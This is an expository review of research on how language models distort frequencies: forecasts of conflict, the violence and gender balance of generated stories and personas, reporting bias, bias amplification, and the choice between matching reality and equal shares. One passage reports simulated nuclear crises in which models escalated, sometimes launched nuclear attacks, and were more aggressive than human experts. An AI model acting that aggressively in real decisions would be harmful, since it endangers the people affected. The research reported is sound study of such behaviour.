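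The model's recall of 0.385 means it correctly predicted 25 escalations. Its F1 of 0.278 implies that it predicted escalation about 115 times, or in 37 percent of cases, while escalation actually occurred in 21 percent. In the best version of the system, the model first identified why it was uncertain and then followed a matching instruction, such as comparing sources that disagreed. That raised F1 to 0.379 but also raised the predicted frequency to about 54 percent, even further from the actual frequency. Predicting escalation every time would give an F1 of 0.347, higher than the model's original 0.278, so the score favors frequent warnings.

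Forecasts of the number of deaths are less informative. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 forecast monthly death tolls in five countries. Without recent information, GPT-4's average absolute error ranged from 176 deaths in Iran to 513 in Sudan. Absolute errors don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

The recorded death tolls are uncertain too. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) gave experts the number of deaths recorded for an event and asked how likely the true number was to fall within various ranges. Undercounting matters less for predictions of escalation, which depend on a ratio. If a database misses half of all deaths every month, the percentage increase from one month to the next stays the same. But if journalists leave when the fighting gets worse, the database may miss the escalation.

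### Simulated crises

Some researchers have models make the decisions in a crisis instead of forecasting them. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

The games look too violent compared with the many crises that real nuclear powers have been through since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, but those crises may have been less severe. Every game started from a serious crisis, 12 of the 21 had a deadline, and random accidents occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. A proper comparison would use equally severe real crises, and there have been very few.

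Researchers can also compare models with human players. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The rate of violence also depends on how the researcher asks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models' decisions change when someone rewords a crisis prompt or runs it again. It also cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

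### Stories with little conflict

Language models seem to write nonviolent stories unless asked for violence, even though web text often mentions murder. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In most of the stories, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and revives a tradition or organizes an event to solve a minor problem threatening the community. Rettberg and Wigers found that the stories sanitized real-world conflicts, so a story for a country at war could be about a festival.

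*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) measured relationships between characters in science fiction. It compared about 250 stories from each of four models with 168 human stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. Two characters counted as connected if they appeared in the same short passage. A program labeled each passage positive or negative, and each relationship was scored +1 or −1 based on the passages the characters shared.

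About 47 percent of the relationships in the human stories were positive. Among the models, the share ranged from about 62 percent for GPT-4o mini to about 83 percent for GPT-4o. These shares are calculated as (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* is the average score: −0.061 for the human stories, 0.235 for GPT-4o mini and 0.659 for GPT-4o.

The labels describe the mood of a passage, so two friends who fight a monster together could count as having a negative relationship. Old science fiction may also be more violent than other human writing. Still, all four models differed from the human stories in the same direction. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

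Human fiction is a poor guide to how often violence happens, so neither result shows that the models' stories are less violent than life. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compared film deaths listed on a fan website with US deaths in 2021. Films greatly overrepresented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents, and underrepresented the other leading causes. In the official figures, heart disease caused 20 percent of deaths, and all causes outside the leading ones together caused 23 percent. In the films, deaths from these non-leading causes outnumbered deaths from heart disease by more than 800 to one.

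That ratio is only a rough guide. The films come from many countries and decades, fans may be more likely to list a dramatic death than a quiet one, and "other" includes every death the researchers' search terms didn't match. But even if the ratio were much smaller, a model could write stories that are less violent than films and still far more violent than ordinary life. To test this, researchers would have to count assaults and killings per character in the model's stories and compare them with real rates over a similar period.

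### Judged causes of death

In a series of experiments reported in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur and found two kinds of error in their answers.

People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Suppose one cause kills 10 people a year and another kills 100,000, and someone guesses 100 and 20,000. The second cause is 10,000 times as common as the first, but by these guesses it is only 200 times as common. In a regression like the one used for jobs, this error would appear as a slope below 1.

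People also exaggerated some causes of death relative to others that were equally common. For example, if two causes each killed 1,000 people a year, someone might guess 5,000 for one and 500 for the other. A slope can't capture this error, because the two causes have the same real frequency. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced the errors to several possible sources, including how often people encounter a cause and how memorable it is. According to *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, later work by Slovic and colleagues showed that people overestimate memorable dangers such as plane crashes and homicides.

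No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the 1978 experiments with language models. Researchers have tested the models for a related bias, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares the probability a model gives for an outcome with and without a recent example of it in the prompt. This measures how much one example changes the answer, but not whether the answer was accurate without the example.

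This would be fairly easy to repeat, since official tables give the number of deaths from each cause. But a model may have seen those tables in training, so researchers should also have it describe several hundred people who died in the United States in a given year, then count the causes of death in those descriptions.

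## Whether the skew comes from the text or from the model

Suppose murder causes 1 percent of real deaths, 20 percent of the deaths people write about and 30 percent of the deaths in a model's output. (All these figures are invented.) Murder is then 30 times too common in the output, and most of that excess was already in the text. A simple identity separates the two parts:

model share / world share = (text share / world share) × (model share / text share)

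Here, 30 = 20 × 1.5, where 20 is the skew in the text and 1.5 is the model's change to it. If the model's share were 10 percent, the second factor would be 0.5. The model would have halved the text's exaggeration, but murder would still be ten times too common in its output.

Professionals were 10.4 percent of the world's workers, 52.2 percent of job mentions in books, and 26.6 to 62.2 percent of the invented roles that Bian and colleagues collected. The text factor (the share in books divided by the share of workers) is therefore about 5, and the model factor (the share of invented roles divided by the share in books) ranges from 0.5 to 1.2.

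That calculation uses books as a stand-in for the training data, which most companies keep secret. If professionals made up only 30 percent of the job mentions in the real training text (an invented figure), the text factor would fall to 2.9 and the model factor would range from 0.9 to 2.1. At the highest share, the model would then appear to double the skew in the text instead of adding slightly to it. A poor stand-in shifts skew from one factor to the other without changing the total, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

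### Whether models overcome reporting bias

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tests three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's experiments. It uses US statistics to estimate how often a person does various things in a lifetime, from breathing to being arrested. It compares these frequencies with counts from web text and with the scores the models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ...".

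The text counts had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.94 from the real frequencies, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so the models were further from reality than the text was. The models were more accurate than the text on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

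Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplified the bias in their training text. But the counts came from a different collection of text, and Shwartz and Choi point out that BERT learned partly from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. When BERT filled the gap in "The person ...", it gave "died" and "dies" a combined probability of 22 percent. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore be Wikipedia's own skew.

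Colors give a cleaner test because people can say what color a banana usually is. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colors. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers also named a color less often when mentioning objects that have one typical color (5.6 percent of mentions) than objects that can be any color, such as shirts (20.3 percent), as Grice's maxim predicts.

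The small models that Paik and colleagues tested followed the text more closely than they followed people's ratings. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table shows how often each source gave the most typical color.

| Source of the answer | Objects with one typical color | All objects |
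|---|---|---|
| Counts from books | 43.9% | 36.3% |
| RoBERTa Large | 42.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 80.8% | 64.9% |

As the GPT-3 models grew, their answers at first moved closer to both the book counts and the human ratings. At the largest size, the answers moved slightly away from the book counts but even closer to the human ratings. So by 2022, very large models had overcome at least this kind of reporting bias.

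The result has limits. The two large models saw five worked examples before each question. Without them, PaLM's accuracy on objects with one typical color fell to 53 percent. The prompt also asked what color *most* bananas have, so the answer is more like a stated estimate than a sample. A model could pass this test and still put too many green bananas in its stories. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that books may state the usual color in longer passages, which counts of neighboring words would miss. If so, the right answer was in the text, and the large models made better use of it.

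People write some facts down so rarely that a larger model may not help. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that connect images with text. People caption a photograph "at the game today!" and don't add that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues estimate that, of about two billion web captions, only 0.1 percent describe where one thing is relative to another, and 1.7 percent give a count that matches the picture.

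On questions that require these skills, open models scored 54 points below people on average. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Giving caption writers better instructions helped, because it produced two to three times as many captions with counts and positions. These tests measure skills rather than predicted frequencies, and many of the models are several years old, but the results suggest why color was a favorable case. A model can learn "yellow" from many objects and apply it to bananas. "Before" is harder to learn this way because it looks different in a picture of a game and a picture of an exam.

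### Measuring the text with a model

To calculate the text factor, researchers need to measure the text without a model altering the result. Chi and colleagues found wider gender gaps among simulated film characters than among real Americans, but a language model wrote the characters' answers, so the measurement was not fully independent of the model.

The researchers left each character's gender out of the survey prompt and argue that the gap therefore came from what the characters said and did. But the prompt included each character's name, which usually reveals gender, so GPT-5-mini could have relied on its own stereotypes about, for example, women named Susan.

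The sizes of the differences are also a reason for caution. On a five-point scale, the characters were 1.57 points more favorable than real Americans to giving men priority for scarce jobs, but 1.21 points less favorable to the idea that university matters more for boys. Chi and colleagues suggest that films sharpen contrasts because heroes hold admirable views and villains hold bad ones. That could widen the range of answers, but it doesn't easily explain why the characters' averages differ so much from real Americans' in opposite directions.

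They propose two checks. One gives the model only the basic facts about each character, and the other classifies attitudes directly from the dialogue. If the gap were just as wide without the script, the film could not be its source. People can count simpler traits themselves, as they did with the jobs in G-rated films.

### The dispute over amplification

Amplification is a claim about the second factor, that the model's output is more skewed than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave it an early and influential measure, using software that labels what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. For each activity, they calculated women's share of the people doing it:

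*b* = images with a woman / (images with a woman + images with a man)

Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training images and 84 percent in the software's labels for new images, an amplification of 18 points. The average amplification across activities, each measured in the direction of its original skew, was 5.0 points. In a second task, which involved objects instead of activities, the average was 3.6 points.

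The biased coin suggests how a program could exaggerate the skew in its training data. If most cooks in the data are women and a picture is too unclear to show who is cooking, the program will be right most often by always guessing "woman". This fits the finding that amplification was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender made up more than 70 percent of the training images.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much apparent amplification in image generators comes from a poor comparison. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions are public. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the training images, their measure is

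A = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

For engineers, *T* was 25 and *G* was 10, so A was 40 − 25, or 15 points. But the prompts used the phrase "an engineer", while many captions contained "female engineer" or something similar. Among captions with no gender words, only 10 percent of the engineers were women, which matches *G*, so the model showed no amplification relative to those captions.

The captions have a reporting bias. Writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected, so 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics included a gender word, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The table shows how the average amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike.

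| Comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because a caption containing "female mechanic" specifies which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. Some amplification therefore remains, though in the 4.35-point comparison, the remaining amplification for two of the four prompts could be due to chance.

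Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations in which the majority gender changed between the training images and the output, so their measure can't detect when a model portrays a mostly male job as mostly female, as several language models did with chefs.

Their argument doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Zhao and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same collection. But it means that researchers using the identity should measure the text share in writing that resembles the prompt. For invented roles, short descriptions of people would be a better comparison than every mention of a job in books.

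### Drift towards an ideal

A model could add skew by favoring values that seem good over typical ones. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* with a made-up hobby called glubbing. They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each number. Then they asked it to pick a sample number of hours.

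| Which hours got the best grades | Average the model stated | Average of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Those near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The samples shifted towards the better grades, although the request didn't mention quality. The model gave the correct average in every case, so the shift didn't come from misreading the numbers. The shift was much larger when low numbers got the good grades, which the theory doesn't explain.

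The researchers then turned to 500 real topics, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate prompts, they asked for the average *A*, the ideal *I* and a sample *S*, and calculated

α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. If a model gave an average of 4 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3 (invented numbers), α would be 1, and the sample would be halfway between the average and the ideal.

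For GPT-4, α was positive for 304 of the 444 scorable topics, or 68 percent, compared with about half expected by chance. In a medical version, GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, and 26 of its estimates were on the same side of its own average as the ideal. The ideal was usually a faster recovery, so a hospital that relied on such estimates might plan to send patients home too early.

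These averages are the model's own estimates, not real base rates. If GPT-4 overestimated how much television people watch, a drift towards a lower ideal could bring its samples closer to the real average. A skewed distribution could also produce some positive scores. A few people who watch television all day raise the average above what most people watch, so a model that named the most common amount would appear to drift towards moderation. Skew can't explain the glubbing result, because the list of hours was symmetrical.

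The drift seems to begin before post-training. Of the five Llama models tested both before and after, four already showed a clear drift beforehand. The share of samples on the ideal's side then rose in all five, from 73 to 78 percent for Llama 3 70B. Some of the drift may therefore come from the training text, since people often write about how things should be.

Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that the same drift could underlie gender bias. If a model's ideal workforce has more women than the workforce it describes as average, the drift might explain why women dominate stories about jobs that are mostly male. Their experiments don't test this, but researchers could ask a model for the average and ideal share of women in each occupation and compare both with its stories. The model's ideal might differ from people's, because the pulls the team measured in models had almost no correlation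 with those in people (−0.02).

### Traits that set a group apart

A model may also exaggerate whatever distinguishes one group from another. Psychologists call a trait representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide, so R is more than 5. Someone who judges by R will imagine that most people of Irish descent have red hair, even though most don't.

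Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for this habit in six models' descriptions of US political parties. Using ten questions from a national election survey, they compared where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves with where the models placed each party. They measured exaggeration with γ in this equation:

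predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.5 puts the predicted Republican average at 6. An equal exaggeration for Democrats would put them at 2, which would double the gap between the parties. (These numbers are invented.)

The average γ over the questions was 0.89 for GPT-4. Across the models, it ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. It was 0.44 for people who answered the same question about the parties. Most models exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values, where Llama 3 8B's γ was negative.

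The comparison with voters is slightly unfair because voters placed themselves, while the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party's leaders may hold stronger views than its voters. People faced the same difficulty, so the models' exaggeration beyond the human figure is better evidence than their total exaggeration. It still doesn't prove that the models added the excess, since people who write about politics may exaggerate more than people who answer surveys.

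The evidence that R causes the exaggeration is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues measured how much weight the predictions gave to the most distinctive answers, and it was usually positive. But on the election questions about Republicans, it was negative for Llama 2 70B and close to zero for GPT-4, even though both models exaggerated the Republican position.

Overweighting distinctive traits would also fit the fact that nearly all of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black, since being Black is distinctive of real patients whether or not most of them are Black. It would not explain why the job personas included too few Black workers in most occupations.

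### Eleven words in most of the stories

Preference data, the comparisons of answers used in post-training, can change a model's output out of proportion to their quantity. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3, using five versions of the prompt "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51 percent, "keeper" in 48 percent and the name Elias in 26.5 percent.

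OLMo 3's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search them for the source of the skew instead of relying on a stand-in. The table gives how often each word appears per million words.

| | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |
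| Librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 68 |

Here the identity can include post-training fiction as an extra step. "Elias" is about 600 times as common in the models' stories as in the pretraining fiction. It is 13 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, and 46 times as common in the models' stories as in the post-training fiction. This division is rough because the last column combines four models and the training data belong to one. But the words are too rare in ordinary fiction for inheritance from it to explain the result.

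Even in post-training, fewer than 4 percent of the stories overall contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the examples the model learned to imitate to 8.0 percent in the preferred answers from pairs of answers, and to 10.9 percent in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning (training by reward). A model that imitated any of these collections would still write far fewer lighthouse stories than these models do.

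However, a model isn't rewarded for matching shares. As with the biased coin, if one kind of story reliably scores a little better than the others, the model can raise its average reward by writing that kind nearly every time. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a similar loss of variety after preference training in two other tasks, one of them involving matching words with colors.

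Hamilton and Mimno speculate that lighthouses score well because they are safe. Many of the other post-training stories contained adult material or copyrighted characters, and training may have steered the models away from these. They traced the words through the data but did not retrain the model. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories that contain those words would be a direct test. If the lighthouses disappeared and the new stories were varied, those examples would be the cause. If the model settled on some other small set of characters and places, the training method would more likely be the source of the sameness, and the data would only have determined which story the model repeated.

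## When a divergence counts as a distortion

About 15 percent of US engineers are women, but women made up 78 percent of the engineers in Gemini 2.5's personas. The divergence is 63 percentage points, and anyone with the same data will get the same number. Whether it is also a distortion depends on what the personas should have looked like. If they should match the workforce, the model is 63 points off. If they should include equal numbers of women and men, the model is 28 points off and the real workforce is 35 points off.

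### Four standards

Researchers judge a model's output by four main standards: whether it matches reality, whether it gives every group an equal share, whether it matches some other stated ideal, and whether it follows what the task calls for.

Researchers usually choose matching reality as the standard when official figures exist, as in the studies that compared invented patients with real ones. But a researcher can measure the gap between a model's output and official figures without believing the model should close it. Van der Linden and colleagues say their labor statistics are a descriptive baseline, not a normative ideal. They still call the gaps "distortions", which suggests the models got something wrong.

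*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) used equal shares as the target in its experiments on image generators. A set of pictures of librarians would get a perfect score for gender if half of the librarians were men, regardless of the share of men among real librarians. The paper doesn't claim that this target is always right. Its definition also allows real-world shares or any other target that suits the population, and its method for reducing bias lets users set their own targets.

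*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) allows similar flexibility, defining one kind of bias as a difference between a model's predictions and an "ideal distribution", which researchers choose for each application. The ideal could be the real shares, equal shares or something else. If people can't agree on exact shares, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing on a direction, such as moving the pronouns for computer scientists closer to an even split. They also point out that a model can be biased in one application and unbiased in another, so it makes little sense to call a model biased without naming the application.

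*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also defines bias against an ideal, but its method doesn't require choosing one. The method subtracts the ideal share from both the share in the training images and the share in the output, then compares the two results. The ideal cancels out, leaving only the change from training to output. For example, if women were 40 percent of the people in the training images and 30 percent in the output (invented numbers), the change would be a drop of 10 percentage points, whatever the ideal share.

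| Ideal share of women | Bias in training images | Bias in output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 points | −20 points | 10 points |
| 25% | +15 points | +5 points | 10 points |

The change is 10 points in both rows, but the model increased the bias in the first and reduced it in the second. So researchers can measure how far a model's output departs from its training data without choosing an ideal, but they need one to judge whether the change is an improvement. Seshadri and colleagues' measure of amplification has an ideal of 50% built in, because it subtracts 50 from every percentage.

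Under the last standard, whether a divergence counts as a distortion depends on the task. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) divides tests of fairness into three kinds. Descriptive tests concern facts about the world, such as which groups an occupation employs in unusually high numbers. Normative tests concern how people should act, such as whom a bank should give a loan. Correlation tests check for associations without specifying a fact or a norm, for example by having a model complete "The woman worked as ..." and "The man worked as ...".

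Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that more than half were correlation tests. Most of the story and persona studies covered so far are also correlation tests, because a request for a story about an engineer doesn't say whether the engineer should be typical. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model should have treated two groups differently. Of the 37 sets, 32 rewarded models for treating groups the same, even though the correct answer sometimes differs by group. For instance, the US military draft applies only to men.

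### The case for matching reality

The argument for matching reality goes roughly like this.

1. People treat a model's output as information about how common things are.
2. If the frequencies in the output are false, those people will come to believe something false.
3. A model should not give people false beliefs.
4. So the frequencies in a model's output should match the real ones.

The first premise is clearly true when someone asks a model for a frequency. It is less clear for fiction, since a crime novelist makes no claim about the murder rate and a reader sees only a few of a model's stories.

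Fiction could still affect what people believe. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues assume that stories shape beliefs and morals, especially in children, but they studied only the stories. The dispute over television suggests that any effect on beliefs about frequency may be small. There is some evidence that pictures affect such beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues note that image search results shifted people's beliefs about the share of women in an occupation, and the experiment on age found a modest effect. The second premise could therefore be partly true even if the first is false as a claim about what readers think they are doing.

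The second premise has a different weakness, since correct frequencies can also mislead. Rooein and colleagues found 55 percent more appearance-related attributes in children's stories with a girl as the main character than in those with a boy. Matching the real share of female characters would remove at most one source of false beliefs, because a model could still describe those characters in ways that give children a false idea of what girls are like.

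The third premise is hard to reject, but false beliefs aren't the only possible harm. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that accurate shares can make an existing inequality look natural. A child who reads fifty stories in which nearly all the engineers are men may conclude that engineering is for men, which doesn't follow even if the stories match the real share of men among engineers.

One answer is that the fault lies in the inference, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the same shares and nobody accuses it of endorsing them. This answer works better for a table than for a story, because a table can come with an explanation of how the shares arose and have changed, while a story about an engineer normally has no such explanation.

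The argument therefore gives a strong reason to match reality when people rely on the output as evidence, but a weaker one for fiction, where the effect on beliefs is uncertain and accuracy has drawbacks.

### The case for equal shares

Supporters of equal shares often begin by arguing that visibility matters. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which young people who didn't see people like themselves in a career were less likely to consider it possible or desirable. A model that shows every group equally often in every job avoids giving children the impression that some jobs are not for people like them.

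One objection to equal shares is that they can misinform. Someone who believed a portrayal of the engineering workforce as half female would overestimate women's real share by 35 percentage points and might see no need to ask why so few women become engineers. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a related concern, "diversity-washing", in which an organization shows more people from minority groups than it really includes. A picture of a boardroom full of women of color could make a company or an industry look more open than it is.

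Equal shares also depend on which groups are listed. With four racial groups, each gets 25 percent. Adding Native American and multiracial people lowers each group's share to about 17 percent, although the population hasn't changed. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) gives a precise example of the problem, in which a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to choose at random.

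| Random choice between | Each Democrat | Each Republican | Any Democrat | Any Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Parties | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

A newspaper can't give equal coverage to every candidate and also to every party if the parties have different numbers of candidates. Similarly, a model can't give equal shares to White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people and also to White and non-White people.

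Balancing one trait in generated images can skew another. Shukla and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make pictures of 26 occupations, and tried to balance one of eight traits at a time. The targeted trait usually became more balanced, but in over 29 percent of cases other traits became more skewed. In another example, making pictures of athletes more ethnically diverse made them less balanced by gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men.

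Finally, equal shares can't be a general standard for the frequencies of events, because the reason for equal shares is fairness to people. If a model applied the standard to house fires, half of the homes in its stories would have a serious fire, and nobody proposes this. The standard may still apply to who suffers or causes an event.

### Accuracy against equality

In *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues tried to separate questions that need accuracy from those that need equal treatment. They collected 19 US statistics that differ by gender or race, including unemployment, voter turnout, recorded crime and life expectancy. For each, they wrote factual questions and questions about individuals.

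The questions of fact ask which of two genders or four racial groups has the highest or lowest rate. The questions about individuals describe a situation and four randomly generated people. For example, a supermarket security guard has to judge which of the four is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. Group statistics don't identify the person, so Huang and colleagues want a model's choices to be spread evenly across the groups.

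They score the first kind of question by accuracy and the second by a combination of two measures.

- **Evenness, *E*:** this is the Shannon entropy of the answers divided by its highest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1 however many groups there are.
- **Consistency, *C*:** this is *e*^−D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question. It is 1 if the model chooses the groups in the same proportions both times.

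The fairness score is *E* + *C* − *EC*, which is 1 if either measure is 1. A model that always chose a man would therefore count as fair, because it would choose men equally often for the good and the bad outcome.

The table gives some of the results from the version of the paper called *FACT-OR-FAIR*, as percentages. The first two models generate text, the other two generate images, and all four date from 2024 or earlier.

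| Model | Accuracy on facts, gender | Accuracy on facts, race | Fairness to individuals, gender | Fairness to individuals, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 55 | 98 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 97 | 47 | 99 | 97 |
| DALL-E 3 | 58 | 30 | 96 | 85 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 49 | 24 | 92 | 30 |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time for gender and 25 percent for race, so the image generators hardly did better than chance on the facts.

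Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how accurate and even a set of answers can be at the same time. Suppose a question has *k* options and the model gives the correct one with frequency *a*. The wrong answers share the remaining 1 − *a*, and the entropy is highest when they share it equally, so that each gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). The evenness score therefore can't exceed

*E*max = −[*a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / ln *k*

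| Accuracy | Highest evenness, two options | Highest evenness, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The derivation correctly shows that a model can't always give the same correct answer to a question and also spread its answers to that question evenly. The phrase "trade-off between accuracy and fairness" overstates this result, because the derivation doesn't show that a model must give up accuracy on facts to treat individuals equally. Those are different questions, and GPT-4o did well on both, scoring 96 percent on the facts about gender and 98 percent on fairness to individuals.

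The limit also applies only to evenness, not to the combined fairness score. Suppose a model answers questions about race by always naming the group with the highest rate, even when asked for the lowest. It will be right half the time, with an evenness of 0 but a consistency of 1, which gives it a perfect fairness score. A perfect score on evenness alone would require 25 percent accuracy.

Nor does the formula cover the frequencies in stories, where being accurate means matching a set of shares and not naming one group. A simpler limit applies there. If the real share of women is *p* percent and the model's share is *q* percent, then

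|*q* − *p*| + |*q* − 50| ≥ |*p* − 50|

For engineers, *p* is 15, so a model's distance from reality and its distance from equal shares must add up to at least 35 points. Any answer from 15 to 50 percent reaches that minimum, with the 35 points split differently between the two distances. Gemini 2.5's answer of 78 percent gives a total of 91 points, and an answer of 50 percent would have been closer to both standards. For a job that is half female, the minimum is zero, so the two standards don't conflict.

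Deciding which questions have a factual answer also takes judgment. When the prompt stated which race had the highest rate of something, GPT-4o chose a person of that race in 50 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. Huang and colleagues count this as a cognitive error. In the shoplifting question, a guard should go by what people did and not by their race, but that is mainly a moral objection. A group's rate can be useful evidence about a person when little else is known, and whether people should use it depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues cite medical research in which models that did not account for group differences were worse at correcting racial disparities.

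### Five cases

The four standards give different answers in different situations. The table reuses the invented fire rate of 0.05 percent.

| Case | Match reality | Equal shares | A stated ideal | Let the task decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of a house fire | 0.05%, adjusted for the household | 50%, or the same risk for everyone | No fires | The real risk |
| A simulated population | Census shares | Equal numbers from each group | Extra people from small groups | Depends on the use |
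| One engineer persona | A woman 15% of the time | A woman half of the time | Whatever the user needs | Ask, or offer several |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Almost all White | A quarter from each of four groups | A director's casting | Real shares, unless the user wants otherwise |
| A talking bear | No real figure | Half female, if every bear has a gender | Depends on who chooses | Often leaves it open |

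**A risk estimate** is the easiest case. Someone who asks about fires needs the real risk, even if they think it should be lower. Giving every household the same figure would treat people equally in one sense, but it would mislead those in the most danger. Shah and colleagues distinguish unequal predictions from unequal errors, and say that the ideal for errors is always an equal distribution. A model may give two neighborhoods different risks, but it shouldn't be systematically wrong about one of them, as the models seem to have been about Los Angeles neighborhoods with many Hispanic residents.

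A simulated population should match the real one if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, but real shares may be a poor choice for comparing groups. In a simulation of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1 percent of the public has about ten members, which is too few to say much about them. Survey researchers often interview extra people from small groups, then give each of them less weight in the national total. Whether a simulated sample is good therefore depends on its purpose, and the weights have to fit that purpose.

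**A single persona** can't match a distribution, such as an engineering workforce that is 15 percent female, so a standard for frequencies applies only to the choices a model makes across many users. If the model always picks the most common kind of engineer, every user gets a man. Even if it samples from the real shares, a user who asks for five engineers will get no women about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that software could show users how its personas differ from the real population, or generate a small varied set instead of a single default. A designer who wants to know whether a product works for women could then choose a female persona, even if few women work in the field.

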